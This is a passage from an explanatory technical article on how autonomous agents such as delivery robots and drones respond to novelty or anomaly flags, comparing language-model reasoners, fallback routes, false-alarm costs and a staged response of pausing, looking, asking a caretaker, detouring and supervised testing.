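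Meanwhile the controller keeps the fallbacks within reach by always planning a fallback route alongside the task route, as in the 2023 method of Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone. Here it plans a route to each available fallback, such as landing in a field or a car park, and all these routes begin with the same actions for K time steps, where K is the longest the reasoner may take. After a flag, the drone follows this shared stretch, usually slowing down, and can still reach any of those fallbacks at the end of it. If the reasoner finds the anomaly harmless, the drone returns to its task.

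In all 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the fallback that the language model chose. With the 2023 method, which does not account for the language model's delay, it did so in 23% of cases, and with a controller that started planning a fallback only after the danger was confirmed, in 15%.

These figures don't measure whether the language model chose correctly. In a separate test with written scenarios about an air taxi, GPT-4 ordered a fallback for 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones when it reasoned step by step. But it took 18.9 seconds on average to answer when queried from the drone's computer, and the simulation allowed 1.5. The simulated drone, which averaged 2.5 m/s, would fly 47 metres in 18.9 seconds and less than 4 metres in 1.5. For the flights with a real drone, Sinha and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took 3.1 seconds but, in the air-taxi test, missed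 18% of the dangerous anomalies and ordered a fallback for 28% of the harmless ones. Newer models may be faster and more accurate, but designers still have to set K for the slowest answer they will accept.

The guarantee holds only if the answer arrives within K steps. Sinha and colleagues don't specify which fallback the controller should use if the answer takes longer. A simple solution would be to choose one in advance.

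### What false alarms cost

How much the agent loses with each response depends on how reliable the novelty flag is. Goel and colleagues tested an image detector that judges whether an episode contains anything novel. With a threshold that catches 95% of novel episodes, it clears only 31.3% of normal ones. A stricter threshold catches 66.5% and clears 80.6%. Up to 95% of the detector's flags were correct, but most of the test episodes were novel, which raises that figure.

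Novelty is usually rare in a running system. Suppose 10 of 1,000 episodes are novel. At the sensitive setting, the detector raises about 680 false alarms (990 × 0.687) and catches 9.5 of the 10 novel episodes on average.

| Threshold and test set | Flags | Correct flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, known novelties | 690 | 9.5 | 1.4% |
| Strict, known novelties | 199 | 6.7 | 3.3% |
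| Strict, novelties unknown to the developers | 301 | 8.5 | 2.8% |

Suppose every novelty in the corridor example is a slippery floor. Halting at a good floor yields −1 instead of the 10 for a delivery, so each false alarm loses 11. Halting at a slippery floor yields −1 instead of −200, a gain of 199. The next table shows the total of these losses and gains over the 1,000 episodes, compared with ignoring every flag.

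| Response to every flag | Loss per false alarm | Gain per novelty caught | Total, sensitive | Total, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 11 | 199 | −5,590 | −790 |
| Detour | 4 | 206 | −760 | +600 |
| Ask | 2 | 204 | +580 | +970 |
| Test | 0.5 | 164 | +1,220 | +1,000 |

A robot that halts at every flag would do better without the detector. The detour is worthwhile only with the strict threshold. The test does best with both thresholds because it loses so little on each false alarm, even though it sometimes makes the robot fall. It is also the only response that does better with the sensitive threshold. The best threshold therefore depends on what the agent does after a flag, so a designer can't tune the detector separately from the selector. The test's totals would be worse if it marked floors.

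Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, avoid a hand-set threshold because choosing one requires some idea of the novelties to come. Their detector compares how well an agent's world model predicts with and without its latest observation and its memory. They suggest that when the detector finds novelty, the agent either halt for an operator or adapt while running, depending on the stakes. Without a threshold, designers have one less difficult parameter to set, but they also lose an easy way to make the detector stricter for a halt than for a photograph.

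Measured error rates may not carry over to a new place either. In a driving simulation, Sinha and colleagues tested a detector that works directly from camera images. It flagged 5% of ordinary scenes when its reference images came from the same routes as the test, and 57% when they came from other routes.

A slower check can remove many false alarms before the agent does anything disruptive. If a reasoner with GPT-4's error rates from the air-taxi test reviewed the 690 flags, it would order a fallback about 76 times and be right in 8.5 of those cases. This assumes the reasoner would do equally well on a different kind of scene, which nobody has tested.

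### A staged response for the delivery robot

These results suggest starting with responses that lose little when the flag is wrong. The delivery robot could deal with the dark patch as follows.

| Stage | What the robot does | When it moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Brakes on the tiles, or a little further back if it would block a door | After two seconds, if the flag persists |
| Look | Photographs the patch from several angles without touching it | When it recognises something harmless and crosses, or after 20 seconds |
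| Ask | Sends the caretaker the pictures and the action it proposes | When he answers, or after two minutes |
| Detour | Takes the longer route | When it has delivered the parcel |
| Supervised test | Returns without a parcel and rolls one wheel onto the patch while the caretaker watches | When someone has corrected the model |

To compare this with asking straight away, suppose again that the patch is slippery with probability 0.1. Pausing to look loses 0.3 because of the time it takes. From the pictures, the agent recognizes half of the good floors as safe and never mistakes a slippery one for safe. The caretaker answers within the deadline 70% of the time, and asking loses 2 whether he answers or not.

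After looking, the robot crosses in 45% of cases. In the other 55%, the chance that the floor is slippery has risen to 18%. Asking is then worth 0.7 × 9.27 + 0.3 × 6 − 2, or 6.29, only slightly better than taking the detour without asking. The whole sequence is worth 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 6.29 − 0.3, or about 7.7. If the robot asked the same caretaker straight away, it would get about 6.5.

The order of the stages should depend on the selector's inputs. If the caretaker answers in time on fewer than about 61% of occasions, the robot should skip the question and take the detour. The look must also be reliable, because the sequence loses about 1.0, nearly all of its advantage, if the robot wrongly clears one slippery floor in twenty after looking.

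The supervised test helps with later deliveries, not today's, because the robot will meet the patch again tomorrow. If nobody has answered, the probability that the floor is fine is still 0.82, and knowing that it is fine would gain 4 on each later delivery. Even if the test takes up 20 in caretaker time, the total expected gain exceeds that by the seventh delivery. The caretaker may also recognise varnish before the wheel touches it.

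### How staging goes wrong

Each stage takes time, and later options may expire while the agent works through earlier ones. Designers should set deadlines by working backwards from the last moment the final fallback is possible. If a hovering drone has 60 seconds of battery left, needs 25 to reach its landing place and spends 10 looking, it can wait at most 25 seconds for an answer.

The agent can also switch repeatedly in and out of normal operation. The robot clears the patch from one angle, moves half a metre, sees a new reflection and pauses again. A stricter condition for returning to normal operation reduces this switching, but it keeps the human or the fallback in control for longer. LazyDAgger added such a condition to SafeDAgger, and handovers in the peg task fell from 3.89 to 1.46 per successful attempt.

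Storing the verdict also helps, so that the same harmless object doesn't trigger the reasoner twice. Sinha and colleagues suggest this as future work. But a stored verdict can be wrong or go out of date. If the robot records "dark patch in the main corridor, harmless" after seeing a shadow, it may ignore spilt water there a week later. The record should expire, and apply only while the patch looks the same.

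The last danger is that the fallback becomes permanent. The detour works and raises no flags, so nothing prompts the selector to reconsider it. The robot keeps delivering every parcel late, although the varnish may have dried within a day. Ending the fallback can't depend on the robot observing that the patch is dry, because the robot no longer goes there. The selector needs a date or a number of deliveries after which the robot looks at the patch again, and the supervised test needs a named person to arrange it.
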